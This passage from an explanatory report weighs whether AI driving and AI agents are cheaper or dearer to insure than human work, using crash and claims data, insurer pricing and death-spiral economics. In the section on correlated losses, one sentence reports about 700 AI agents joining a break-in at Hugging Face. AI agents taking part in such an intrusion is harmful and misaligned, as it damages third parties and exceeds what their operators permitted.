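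Buchmueller and DiNardo (2002), in *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?*, compared New York with two neighbours. Pennsylvania made no such reform, and Connecticut restricted premiums only for small firms and still let them vary with age. Using a national household survey covering 1987 to 1996, they found that coverage among people in New York's small firms fell and the insured grew older, as the critics had said. But Pennsylvania and Connecticut saw almost identical changes. Insurance was declining across the country, and New York's enrolment had dropped by 8.6 percent in the six months before the law took effect.

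The one effect they found was that HMOs gained ground in New York, apparently because healthier customers moved to them from more expensive policies. This is close to what the Rothschild and Stiglitz model predicts, since low-risk customers settle for less cover instead of none. An insurer that specialised in generous policies would have lost young customers and seen its costs rise. It could honestly have reported a death spiral, even though the number of people with insurance was no lower than it would have been otherwise. So we can't tell from individual insurers' complaints whether a whole market is collapsing.

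Australia may have come closer to a marketwide spiral. Frech and Smith report that the share of Australians with private supplementary health insurance fell from about 50 percent in 1985 to 32 percent in 2000, under mandatory community rating. From July 2000 the government let premiums depend on the age at which a person joined, which gave young people a reason to join early. Coverage had jumped to 43 percent by the middle of that year and then held steady. The government had also increased its tax subsidy, so the recovery does not show how much of the decline was due to selection. The decline was also slow, at a little over one percentage point a year.

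### How common are death spirals?

The most sceptical survey is Siegelman's *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets: An Exaggerated Threat* (2004). Siegelman, a law professor, objected that American courts and regulators cited death spirals to justify their decisions, often with little evidence. He reviews the standard examples and finds most of them weak.

Members of nineteenth-century mutual societies all paid the same amount each year to cover death and disability. Historians who examined the accounts of Canadian societies found many still financially sound in the 1920s, and research on American ones suggests that they coped well with adverse selection. This evidence casts doubt on the traditional account, in which the young dropped out, payments rose and the societies collapsed. Blue Cross and Blue Shield gave up community rating for groups in the late 1950s, supposedly because rivals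 had taken the healthy customers. But a study of medical expenses from that decade found that its group members were no costlier than those of its competitors. People who bought its policies individually were costlier, and Blue Cross screened such applicants much less carefully than its rivals did.

Siegelman accepts that Harvard had a death spiral, but points out that employees there were choosing among close substitutes. Switching health plans is a much smaller step than going without insurance, so the Harvard case is weak evidence that an entire market would unravel. Siegelman also quotes Pauly's remark that a little adverse selection may be enough to unravel a market in theory, but a little consumer inertia is then enough to hold it together.

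The essay appeared before the CHIP study and in the same year as the Minnesota one, so its count of one well-documented spiral is now too low. Its main point, that documented spirals are rare, has held up better, since Frech and Smith say the same even though they believe they have found another.

Spirals may be rare because they depend on riskier people buying more insurance, which often doesn't happen. When it does, customers with more cover should make more claims than others whom the insurer considers equally risky. Cohen and Siegelman (2009) reviewed the research in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* and found this pattern in some types of insurance but not in others.

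| Type of insurance | Do riskier people buy more? | Examples from Cohen and Siegelman's review |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Usually | Sicker employees tend to choose more generous plans |
| Annuities, which pay an income for life | Yes | Male buyers in the US and UK die at about two thirds of the usual rate for their age |
| Crops | Yes | Higher-risk American farmers bought more generous versions of most policies |
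| Cars | In some groups | No sign of it among new French drivers, but clear signs among experienced Israeli ones |
| Life | Mostly no | Buyers in the US and UK die at lower rates than the general population |
| Long-term care | Not overall | Cautious buyers, who need less care, offset the riskier ones |

Where people with more generous insurance do file more claims, the cause may be that they take less care, rather than adverse selection. Adverse selection can also occur without making a market collapse. Annuity buyers live noticeably longer than other people, and insurers still sell annuities.

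The results for car insurance matter most here. Chiappori and Salanié studied about 6,000 French drivers with one to three years' experience, using nearly all the information the insurer had, and found that those who bought more cover were no more likely to make a claim. Cohen then studied new customers of an Israeli insurer and again found no link between cover and claims among beginners. But among people who had driven for more than three years, those who chose a low deductible averaged 36 percent more claims than those who chose the standard one.

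Cohen and Siegelman suggest that people learn how risky they are from their driving experience. Israeli drivers could also use what they learned, because insurers there had no reliable way to check a new customer's record with another company. Drivers with poor claims histories were more likely to switch insurers. French insurers share such records, so it would be harder for drivers there to hide a poor history by switching.

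Experienced drivers, then, do seem to buy insurance based partly on private knowledge of their own risk. It is less clear that this knowledge would make the safest drivers the first to hand over driving to AI. Cohen and Siegelman cite British research in which people convicted of speeding or drunk driving rated their own chance of crashing lower than drivers without convictions rated theirs. If bad drivers think they are good, they may see little reason to stop driving. The people still driving could then cost more to insure, but because bad drivers were overconfident, not because careful drivers had worked out that they were paying too much.

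### What the collapsed pools shared

Harvard and CHIP both charged the same price to people with very different expected costs. At Harvard, a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old paid the same extra charge for the same plan. Cohen and Siegelman warn against generalising from Harvard because insurers in many other markets can set prices by age. CHIP charged older members more, but it could not charge a sick member more than a healthy one of the same age and sex.

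The members who left also had close substitutes. Harvard's employees could switch to an HMO once a year and keep most of their benefits, and healthy CHIP members could buy a policy elsewhere at a price that reflected the low costs of other healthy people. An AI driver would have to be a similarly close substitute for driving yourself. It might be for a commuter in a city with driverless taxis, but might not be for a farmer who tows a trailer.

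Something from outside the pool set off each collapse. Harvard withdrew a subsidy, BayState set its premiums too low and then had to raise them, and Prudential stopped admitting new members. Before Harvard withdrew the subsidy, its generous plan had enrolled a steady fifth of the staff, even though the plan's members were already older than those in the HMOs. A cheap and reliable AI could cause a similar shock, as the HMOs' price cuts did.

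Afterwards, nobody paid enough to hold the price down. Prudential's caps slowed the process for a decade, and Massachusetts sustained a similarly generous plan for its state employees by paying a fixed percentage of each plan's premium. The pool emptied in a couple of years where members had to pay the full cost of one another's claims.

Each of these collapses ended one plan, but the surrounding market survived. For human driving to disappear this way, the spiral would have to destroy every insurer's pool of human drivers, including those of insurers willing to cover safe drivers for less. Car insurers can also raise a driver's premium after a crash, which Prudential could not do when a CHIP member fell ill.

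## Where is AI already the cheaper risk?

Adverse selection could push people to hand a line of work over to AI only once AI causes smaller losses in it than people do and insurers charge less because of it. In a few American cities, driverless taxis now crash much less often than human drivers. The evidence that insurers charge less for AI is weaker, and many business insurers want the option of not covering AI at all because they don't know what to charge.

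### How often driverless cars crash

The crash records of people and machines are hard to compare because they follow different reporting rules. Until 2025, US regulators required companies to report almost any contact involving a self-driving car. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage passes a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report it even then. About half of all crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund.

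In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this problem by reading the reports one at a time. They began with 1,692 reports from 2021 to 2024, filed by Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, incidents in which a person was driving, and trivial events such as running over small debris, which left 736 crashes.

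Three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the cases that remained in dispute. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which makes the driverless cars' record look worse. Only 159 crashes, or 22 percent, met the standard.

Waymo cars with no human driver were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 percent lower, or between 60 and 75 percent lower allowing for the margin of error. Both rates exclude freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

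| City | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure is very weak evidence because it comes from only two Waymo crashes. Waymo's advantage over human drivers was smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix, mainly because human drivers in San Francisco had far fewer reported crashes. Waymo's own record was also somewhat worse there. An insurer setting prices city by city would have less reason to favour the driverless car in San Francisco.

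Waymo's advantage looks larger for injuries, with 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile. But the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes of all kinds, so it had no occupants to injure. Waymo may also drive more on slower roads, since almost half of its crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit, so we can't tell how much of the gap this explains.

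Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a rate for its competitors. They warn that the result may not hold for other companies, or for cities that Waymo enters later.

The comparison with Waymo includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone. Adverse selection would depend on the safest drivers switching to Waymo, and they have less to gain than the average driver. Someone who crashed half as often as the average driver would have about two crashes per million miles, still more than Waymo, but someone who crashed a quarter as often would have about one and would not reduce their risk of a crash by switching.

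### Claims against Waymo

Insurance claims are closer than police reports to what an insurer pays for. In *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest generation human driven vehicles*, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, counted liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. They found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers would have had. Compared with people driving newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. This second comparison removes some of the advantage Waymo gets from having modern vehicles.

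There were nine property damage claims and two injury claims. The percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 and 25. The numbers are so small that two more injury claims would have changed the reduction from 92 percent to 84 percent, though that is still a large reduction.

Claims fell further than crashes did in the IIHS study, possibly because of who caused the crashes. A liability insurer normally pays only when its customer is at least partly at fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or possibly was, the main cause of only 10 of its 64 crashes. Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. A car that rarely hits anyone saves its liability insurer a lot of money, even if other drivers still hit it.

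More recent figures cover only crashes. In September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, more than ten times the distance in the claims study. It reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. This is the company's own analysis, but the 82 percent reduction is close to the 81 percent that IIHS found in older data.

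The first step of the argument is therefore well supported for Waymo's service, where AI has fewer crashes and liability claims than human drivers do under roughly similar conditions.

### Half price when a Tesla drives itself

Drivers can't buy a Waymo, so its record doesn't directly affect anyone's car insurance bill. Tesla sells its driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), to the public, and in January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced a cut of about 50 percent in its per-mile rate for miles driven with FSD switched on (Lemonade, 2026). It started selling this insurance in Arizona, with Oregon to follow a month later.

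Lemonade's pricing models use driving data from Tesla to separate the miles a person drove from the miles Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software drove, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurtech Lemonade Starts Autonomous Car Product With Tesla’s Data* (2026). Customers pay the standard rate for the miles they drive themselves and about half that rate for FSD miles. Someone who uses FSD for half of their miles would cut the mileage part of their bill by about a quarter. Lemonade expects to reduce the FSD rate further as Tesla improves the software.

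By September the product had reached Colorado, Indiana and Missouri. Phillips (2026), in *Why One Insurer Is Charging Half Price*, quotes Lemonade's managers as saying that they based the 50 percent discount on data they had analysed, and that public figures showed savings at least as large. New customers were about 70 percent more likely to buy the product than a comparable policy without the discount, which suggests that drivers respond to this sort of price difference.

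The discount is evidence for the second step, because an insurer loses money if it sets such a price too low. It is weaker evidence that AI is safer than people. Lemonade is growing and may accept low profits for a while to attract customers. Drivers may also hand over their easiest miles, such as clear roads in daylight, which would make the software's miles cheaper to insure even if it drove no better than they do. A good pricing model could correct for road and weather, but we can't tell from the size of the discount whether Lemonade's does.

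A 50 percent discount could mean that expected losses fell by more than half. In the textbook exercise that produced a $46.67 premium, the price halves only if the expected loss falls by 70 percent, because the fixed expenses don't shrink. But Lemonade may collect its fixed expenses separately from the mileage rate. If so, a 50 percent fall in expected losses would be enough.

More importantly, Lemonade's discount applies to Tesla's FSD (Supervised), which requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary. Lemonade is therefore pricing the person and the machine together. IIHS warns that this kind of partial automation has risks that a driverless taxi doesn't, because supervising is monotonous and many drivers trust the technology too much. So the discount can't be justified by Waymo's safety record, and it doesn't show what an insurer would charge for a private car with nobody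 at the wheel.

### What insurers still don't know

Other insurers are more cautious. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade group, objects that they still lack credible claims data. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC wants evidence on how often automated cars have losses, how large the losses are, what causes them and what repairs cost. Until then, NAMIC doesn't think insurers can rate automated miles differently from human ones. It objected about two weeks before IIHS announced its study, which would have provided some of the evidence on how often losses occur but none on repair costs.

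Lemonade had already begun to charge different rates for miles driven by people and miles driven by AI, so insurers disagree about how much evidence justifies doing so. Lemonade's access to Tesla's data may explain some of the disagreement.

Actuaries have a standard way of pricing a risk with a short history, which they call credibility. They take a weighted average of the customer's own record and the record of a wider group. In the usual formula, the weight on the customer's own record is

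*Z* = *w* ÷ (*w* + *K*)

Here *w* is the amount of experience, such as miles driven. *K* is large when results vary a lot from year to year and small when the real differences between customers are large. *Z* is close to 0 when there is little experience, so the insurer relies on the group, and it approaches 1 as experience grows.

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied a version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. The weight on each city's own record ranged from 0.12 to 0.46. If a city's record showed 4 crashes per million miles and the average across cities was 6, the insurer's estimate would be about 5 even at the highest weight, because more than half the weight would go to the average. Where Waymo has only just arrived, the insurer has to set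 a price with no local record.

Software updates make the problem worse. The population of human drivers changes slowly, so last year's claims are a good guide to this year's. Jang points out that each release of driving software can change the risk overnight, and that Waymo's software in mid-2024 posed a different risk from its software a year earlier. Splitting the record by city and software version leaves very few crashes in each group. If updates mostly improve the software, old data will make the current version look more dangerous than it is. But an insurer can't know whether the next update will be an improvement, and may charge extra for the uncertainty.

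### Why fewer crashes may not mean a lower premium

An insurer's expected loss depends on the cost of each crash as well as the number of crashes. At the rates in the IIHS study, human drivers crash about 3.2 times as often as Waymo's cars, so the saving would disappear if the average Waymo crash cost about 3.2 times as much as the average human driver's crash.

That could happen for some kinds of cover. Driverless cars carry expensive sensors in exposed places, and Teoh and colleagues note that a very minor impact can damage them and leave the car unable to drive. They excluded most such bumps from their count because an ordinary motorist would not have called the police, but the owner, or an insurer that covers damage to the car, still has to pay for the repair. The Swiss Re and Waymo study doesn't show whether these repairs cancel out the savings from fewer crashes, because it counted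 claims by other people and did not compare what each claim cost. Waymo's claims could also cost less on average, since its crashes cause fewer serious injuries, and injuries can be far more expensive than a broken sensor.

Liability may cost more when it falls on a company. Weil and colleagues expected liability to pass from the driver to the manufacturer as cars became fully autonomous, and Waymo's insurance arrangements for Europe fit that prediction. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), Allianz Partners will provide Waymo with both fleet and product liability insurance for its launches in London and Munich. In the United States, 38 states have rules on liability cover for autonomous vehicles, with minimums ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California, far above what states require of private motorists. A driverless taxi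 company might therefore have few claims per mile and still need to buy a lot of insurance.

Robots in factories and warehouses are an example of AI costing more to insure. PYMNTS reports that Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire, a Japanese insurer, planned to start selling cover for AI robots in November 2026 at premiums about 20 percent above those of its conventional industrial policies. The new policy also pays for replacement workers or rented robots when a robot breaks down, so part of the higher premium is for extra cover. The 20 percent difference is also relative to conventional industrial policies, not to the cost of insuring a person doing the robot's job.

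### Business insurers are backing away

Unlike in driving, insurers don't price AI separately for most companies that use it for office work. These companies' policies predate the technology and neither mention nor exclude it, which insurers call silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how to insure AI agents, places the vast majority of AI agent risk in policies of this kind.

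Under silent coverage, where the policy doesn't mention AI, AI work costs the same to insure as human work. If an accounting firm replaces some junior staff with an AI agent and its insurer never asks how the work gets done, the premium stays the same. The firm may save on wages, but its insurance gives it no reason to prefer one over the other.

Insurers are now trying to end this arrangement. In the United States, Verisk's subsidiary ISO publishes standard policy wording that insurers can adopt. Its exclusion for generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) took effect for general liability policies on 1 January 2026. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators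 had approved over 80 percent of requests by April.

The insurers include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. W.R. Berkley asked for one of the broadest exclusions. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, describes it as an "absolute" exclusion covering the "actual or alleged" use of AI, written for policies that include errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes, and directors and officers insurance, which protects a company's leaders against lawsuits. Under that wording, the insurer would have grounds to refuse a claim even if the person suing the firm had only alleged that AI was involved.

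The number of filings overstates how much cover has disappeared so far. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion, but AIG has said it has no current plans to do so. CSIS also reproduces a chart from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against 8 kinds of corporate insurance. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded, but no company expects every policy to cover every loss. Patent claims, for example, belong under specialist intellectual property insurance, so it is unremarkable that the other seven kinds exclude them.

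Where insurers do apply these exclusions, insurance gives firms a reason to keep people doing the work instead of automating it. The accounting firm's policy would still cover a junior accountant's mistake, but it might not cover the same mistake by an AI agent.

### Unpriceable or simply worse?

Insurers mainly complain that they can't tell whether AI makes more mistakes than people, so an exclusion for AI doesn't show that it does. A February 2026 assessment by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, found that general liability insurers do not currently model or price AI risks. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that their answers mostly reflected opinion, because insurers collect little data on how customers use AI.

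The Geneva Association found that generative AI failed outright on three of nine traditional tests of whether a risk is insurable. One problem was that nobody could put a sensible limit on the largest possible loss. Another was that customers know much more than insurers about which models they use and how carefully they check the results. This could lead to adverse selection among AI users, and Afroze expects companies with the weakest safeguards to be the keenest to buy AI insurance.

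CSIS cites the huge range of past losses as further evidence that AI is hard to price. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over a chatbot's false answer, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS unconvincingly attributes all three to the same failure, a system confidently producing false content. The Arup case was a fraud in which criminals used AI, and the Anthropic settlement concerned the company's use of other people's books. An insurer can learn little from either about the mistakes an AI agent might make while doing someone's accounts.

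The growth in lawsuits is also hard to interpret. CSIS cites data showing that American lawsuits involving generative AI rose 137 percent in the latest year. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI rose more than 300 percent in 2025. If both figures are right, lawsuits grew more slowly than use. That might mean AI is becoming safer per task, or only that lawsuits lag behind use.

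Above all, these figures lack a human benchmark. IIHS could compare Waymo with millions of ordinary drivers on nearby streets. To make the same comparison for accountants, lawyers or doctors, someone would have to measure how often people and AI make costly mistakes on similar cases, and compare the premiums for each. Counting AI lawsuits isn't enough, because human professionals get sued too.

### Who pays when the software is wrong

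Waymo takes responsibility for how its driverless cars drive, and its passengers don't need a policy against the cars' mistakes. Companies that sell AI software to businesses usually leave most of the liability with their customers. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other providers offer similar terms.

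If a firm pays $60,000 a year for an AI service and one error costs a client $2 million, the firm could recover no more than $60,000 from the provider under such a contract. It would have to pay the rest itself or rely on its own insurer. The large providers do agree to protect their customers against some intellectual property claims. For most other harms, a firm that switches from staff to AI is still liable and may no longer be insured.

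AI companies have limited insurance themselves. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, much less than the multibillion-dollar claims it faces.

### Policies written for AI

Some insurers see a business opportunity in the gap. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages, after evaluating the tool. Before agreeing to cover customers, Beazley asks them structured questions about how they manage AI. Specialist firms include Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Afroze lists Chubb among the insurers with custom AI cover, although Chubb has also sought exclusions. An insurer may want to remove AI from its general policies so that it can examine and price the risk separately.

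These policies show that AI can be insured, but their limits are still small, at about $25 million to $50 million per customer. Afroze describes the market as costly and out of reach for many organisations. A company that buys one of these policies because its main policy excludes AI has to pay for both, so insurance makes using AI more expensive, at least until the main policy becomes cheaper.

In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for explicit cover of generative AI. Their answers don't show what insurers actually charge.

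Trout and colleagues think companies could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers cooperate. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from such a market, but he and his colleagues are open about the obstacles. The length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so claims records go out of date before they are long enough to use. They want insurers to test agents directly and set premiums partly from the results, much as a cyber insurer might hire people to probe a customer's defences. Insurers could then charge less for safe agents without waiting years for claims.

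### When many claims arrive together

An AI that makes fewer mistakes than people could still be more expensive to insure, because its losses may be correlated. This means that many claims arise at once from a single cause, such as a fault in a model that many customers use.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 this year. The insurer can expect about 100 claims, costing $10 million in total. If the losses are independent, it will rarely see more than 130 claims, so it needs only a modest reserve beyond the premiums it collects.

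Now suppose that all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and that each year there is a 1 percent chance of a fault that costs each of them $100,000. The expected loss is still $10 million a year. But in most years there are no claims, and in a bad year claims total $1 billion. The insurer has to keep that money available or pay someone else to provide it. If investors charge 5 percent a year for this, it costs $50 million a year, five times the expected loss. Even if the AI's expected loss fell by half, customers would still pay far more than they did when the risks were independent.

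Adding customers enlarges both pools but makes only the independent one more predictable. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers can't afford an AI provider's error that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. Ordinary software has already caused widespread losses of this kind. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide, according to Afroze. Many AI agents can also take part in the same harmful act. The evaluator METR reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

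Human mistakes are less likely to cluster like this, because one accountant's tiredness doesn't make 10,000 others tired on the same day. An insurer might therefore prefer to cover people rather than AI, even if their average loss is somewhat higher, because it can better predict their total losses.

Driving could have the same problem. Cars that run the same software share its faults, and a bad update might cause crashes in several cities before the company could withdraw it. The good record so far doesn't rule this out, since a fault that hasn't yet appeared doesn't affect the average over past miles. A large fleet would need insurance, or enough money of its own, to survive such an event, and its passengers would eventually pay for that in their fares.

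### The comparison by line of business

| Line of business | AI compared with people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis, liability to others | Fewer claims; premium unknown | Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims |
| Private cars with supervised automation | Cheaper at one insurer | Lemonade charges about half as much per mile when a Tesla drives itself |
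| Damage to driverless cars | Unknown | Fewer crashes, but minor impacts can break expensive sensors |
| AI robots in industry | Unknown against workers; dearer than conventional industrial cover | Tokio Marine's premiums are about 20 percent higher, with some extra cover |
| General business liability | No separate price under older policies; sometimes excluded under new ones | Insurers have little data on how customers use AI |
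| Professional liability | Unknown; sometimes excluded | Lawsuit counts don't compare AI with people doing the same work |
| AI agents under specialist policies | Often an added cost; comparison with people unknown | Limits are about $25 million to $50 million per customer |

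## Would the people who do not switch pay more?

A cheap AI raises the premium for the remaining human drivers mainly if the safest drivers switch first. Whether they do depends partly on how much they value driving.

### One pool, three outcomes

Suppose half the drivers in a pool are careful, with an expected loss of $600 a year, and half are careless, with an expected loss of $1,400. Ignoring expenses, the insurer charges everyone the average, $1,000. Anyone can then switch to an AI driver for $400 a year, which is also what its crashes cost. Driving now costs $600 a year more than switching, so people keep driving only if it is worth at least that much to them.

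In Case A, driving is worth $500 a year to careful people and $900 to careless ones. The careful drivers leave, and the premium rises to $1,400 because only careless drivers remain. Driving then costs $1,000 more than AI, so the careless drivers leave too. No other premium would have kept drivers in the pool and covered their costs. A premium of $900 or less would keep both groups, but their average cost is $1,000. A premium between $900 and $1,300 would keep only the careless drivers, who cost $1,400 each.

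The careless drivers' switch is worthwhile because it prevents $1,000 of losses per person and costs them $900 of value. The careful drivers' switch is wasteful because it prevents $200 of losses and costs them $500, and they would have kept driving at a premium of $600.

Case B swaps the two values, so driving is worth $900 to careful drivers and $500 to careless ones. The careless drivers leave, and the premium falls to $600. At that price, careless drivers would want to return, because driving would cost them only $200 more than AI. If returning is easy and insurers can't recognise the people who do it, the premium rises to $900, with three fifths of the careless drivers driving again. Even then, careful drivers pay less than they did before AI arrived.

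In Case C, the insurer charges each driver their own expected loss, and everyone values driving at $700. Careless drivers save $1,000 by switching to AI, so they switch. Careful drivers would save only $200, so they keep driving and still pay $600. They would keep driving even if AI were free.

| | Value of driving to the careful | Value of driving to the careless | Premium at the start | Who switches | Premium for remaining drivers |
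|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | $500 | $900 | $1,000 for everyone | The careful, then the careless | $1,400, until nobody is left |
| Case B | $900 | $500 | $1,000 for everyone | The careless | $600, or up to $900 if some return |
| Case C | $700 | $700 | $600 or $1,400 | The careless | $600 |

If people's taste for driving has nothing to do with how well they drive, equal shares of careful and careless drivers stop driving, and the pooled premium stays at $1,000. The premium rises as it does in Case A only if insurers charge both groups the same and careful drivers are more willing to stop driving.

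### Who hands over the driving first?

No insurer seems to have published the past claims of people who have switched, so the available clues are indirect.

Some of them point to Case B. A driverless taxi is especially useful to people who are too drunk or tired to drive. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes passengers who doze off in Waymo cars, including one on his way home late at night. The IIHS study loosely fits this. Teoh and colleagues found that 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes, as you would expect if the taxis are busier at night. But nobody has published the taxis' mileage by time of day, so the difference could also mean that they cope less well with darkness. A sleepy passenger might otherwise have taken an ordinary taxi, in which case the pool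 of private motorists has not lost a risky trip.

Removing the most dangerous trips from the pool could make a large difference. MATR's *Waymo Study Shows Removing Drunk Drivers Cuts Fatal Crashes Significantly* (2026) summarises an analysis by Waymo's researchers, supported by Mothers Against Drunk Driving, of fatal crashes in America in 2023. They estimated that taking impaired drivers off the road would cut fatal crashes by up to 31 percent. Premiums would not necessarily fall by as much, because insurers also pay for non-fatal crashes, and only about half a percent of the human drivers' crashes in the IIHS data were fatal.

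The people who switch may also be mostly young. Young drivers tend to be expensive to insure, so losing them would lower the pool's average cost. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about driverless taxis in Wuhan, China, found that more than 80 percent of respondents were between 20 and 39, though respondents may differ from regular passengers. Even if young drivers did leave, a driver of 50 would hardly notice, because insurers already charge by age.

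Other clues favour Case A. The British research on convicted drivers suggests that dangerous drivers may be too confident to want a safer alternative. People who drive very little, and so are cheap to insure, may also switch early.

### How closely premiums follow risk

Car insurance in the United States is closer to Case C than to a single pooled price. Jin and Vasserman (2019), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, summarise how insurers there calculate a premium:

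premium = base rate × driver × vehicle × location × tier × coverage + markups and fees

Each factor raises or lowers the price. "Tier" reflects past accidents, traffic violations and financial problems such as bankruptcy. Policies last six months, and claims go straight into databases that other insurers can see. At the insurer studied, a claim raised the next premium by 10 to 50 percent. A careless driver therefore soon pays more after a crash, even after changing insurers.

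Because crashes are rare, past claims only partly separate careful drivers from careless ones, and some pooling survives. The average driver in the study made one liability claim in ten years. Suppose that careful drivers make 0.06 claims a year and careless ones 0.14, in proportion to their expected losses in the example. After five years, about three quarters of the careful drivers and half of the careless ones would still have no claims. If the two groups were equal in size at the start, about 40 percent of the drivers with clean records would be careless.

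The law also preserves some pooling. Insurers have to publish their pricing rules, and in most states a regulator must approve them. A rule that bars insurers from using some factor moves the market away from Case C and toward a shared price. The effect on careful drivers then depends on whether careful or careless people like driving more. The rule would hurt careful drivers in Case A, but in Case B they could end up no worse off once the careless drivers had left.

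Drivers also have fewer ways to escape a high premium than health insurance customers do. Liability cover was compulsory in every state that Jin and Vasserman studied, so drivers can't legally go without insurance when the price rises. They can buy less optional cover or change insurers, but otherwise they have to pay, stop driving or switch to AI.

### Drivers who refused to be monitored

Telematics, the pricing of car insurance from recorded driving, is a useful precedent. Safe drivers have the most to gain from letting an insurer monitor their driving. If they accept, the drivers who refuse are a riskier group, and their premiums could rise.

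Jin and Vasserman tested this with records of more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. The insurer they studied invited new customers to plug a small device into their cars for up to six months, in return for possible discounts later. Drivers who agreed became 30 percent safer while the device was recording. That improvement accounted for 64 percent of the difference in risk between monitored and unmonitored drivers. Much of the rest came from selection, since safer drivers were more likely to volunteer.

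The insurer did not raise prices for unmonitored drivers when it introduced the scheme. Few people volunteered, partly because the average driver would forgo $93 to avoid being monitored. Competition also limited how much the insurer could profitably charge people who refused, since they could go to a rival. The later version of the paper, *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), concludes that the unmonitored pool did not unravel because customers were reluctant to join the scheme and the market was competitive.

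Rival insurers lost some of their safer customers and made less profit, according to *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study. If careful drivers began moving to AI, insurers might likewise absorb some of the loss through lower profits before raising premiums, but they could not do so forever.

Telematics has since become more common. Usage-based policies set premiums from recorded driving and mileage. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reports figures from the research firm J.D. Power showing that 20 percent of customers have one, as do 30 percent of people who have recently shopped for insurance. A survey by LendingTree, a comparison website, found that 26 percent of drivers were enrolled, although 78 percent knew about such schemes. We can't tell from data that end in 2016 whether unmonitored drivers pay more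 now that more drivers have joined.

Wider use of telematics would help careful human drivers by letting them prove that they are careful. In Case A, they leave because the insurer charges them $1,000 instead of $600. If they could plug in a device and pay close to $600, they would stay. Careless drivers would then have to pay closer to their own $1,400.

Monitoring is not available everywhere, though. Insurance Journal's *Customers’ Search for Better Auto Rates Has UBI Heating Up* (2026) reports J.D. Power's finding that only 17 percent of insurers offered usage-based policies to shoppers. It also reports that 57 percent of customers shopped for car insurance in 2025 and that about 30 percent of those changed insurers, or roughly one customer in six. Many drivers stay with their insurer even when they could save money by leaving, and the same inertia would slow a move to AI. Jin and Vasserman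 estimated that the average driver gave up $284 a year by not taking a better offer from a competitor.

### Paying by the mile

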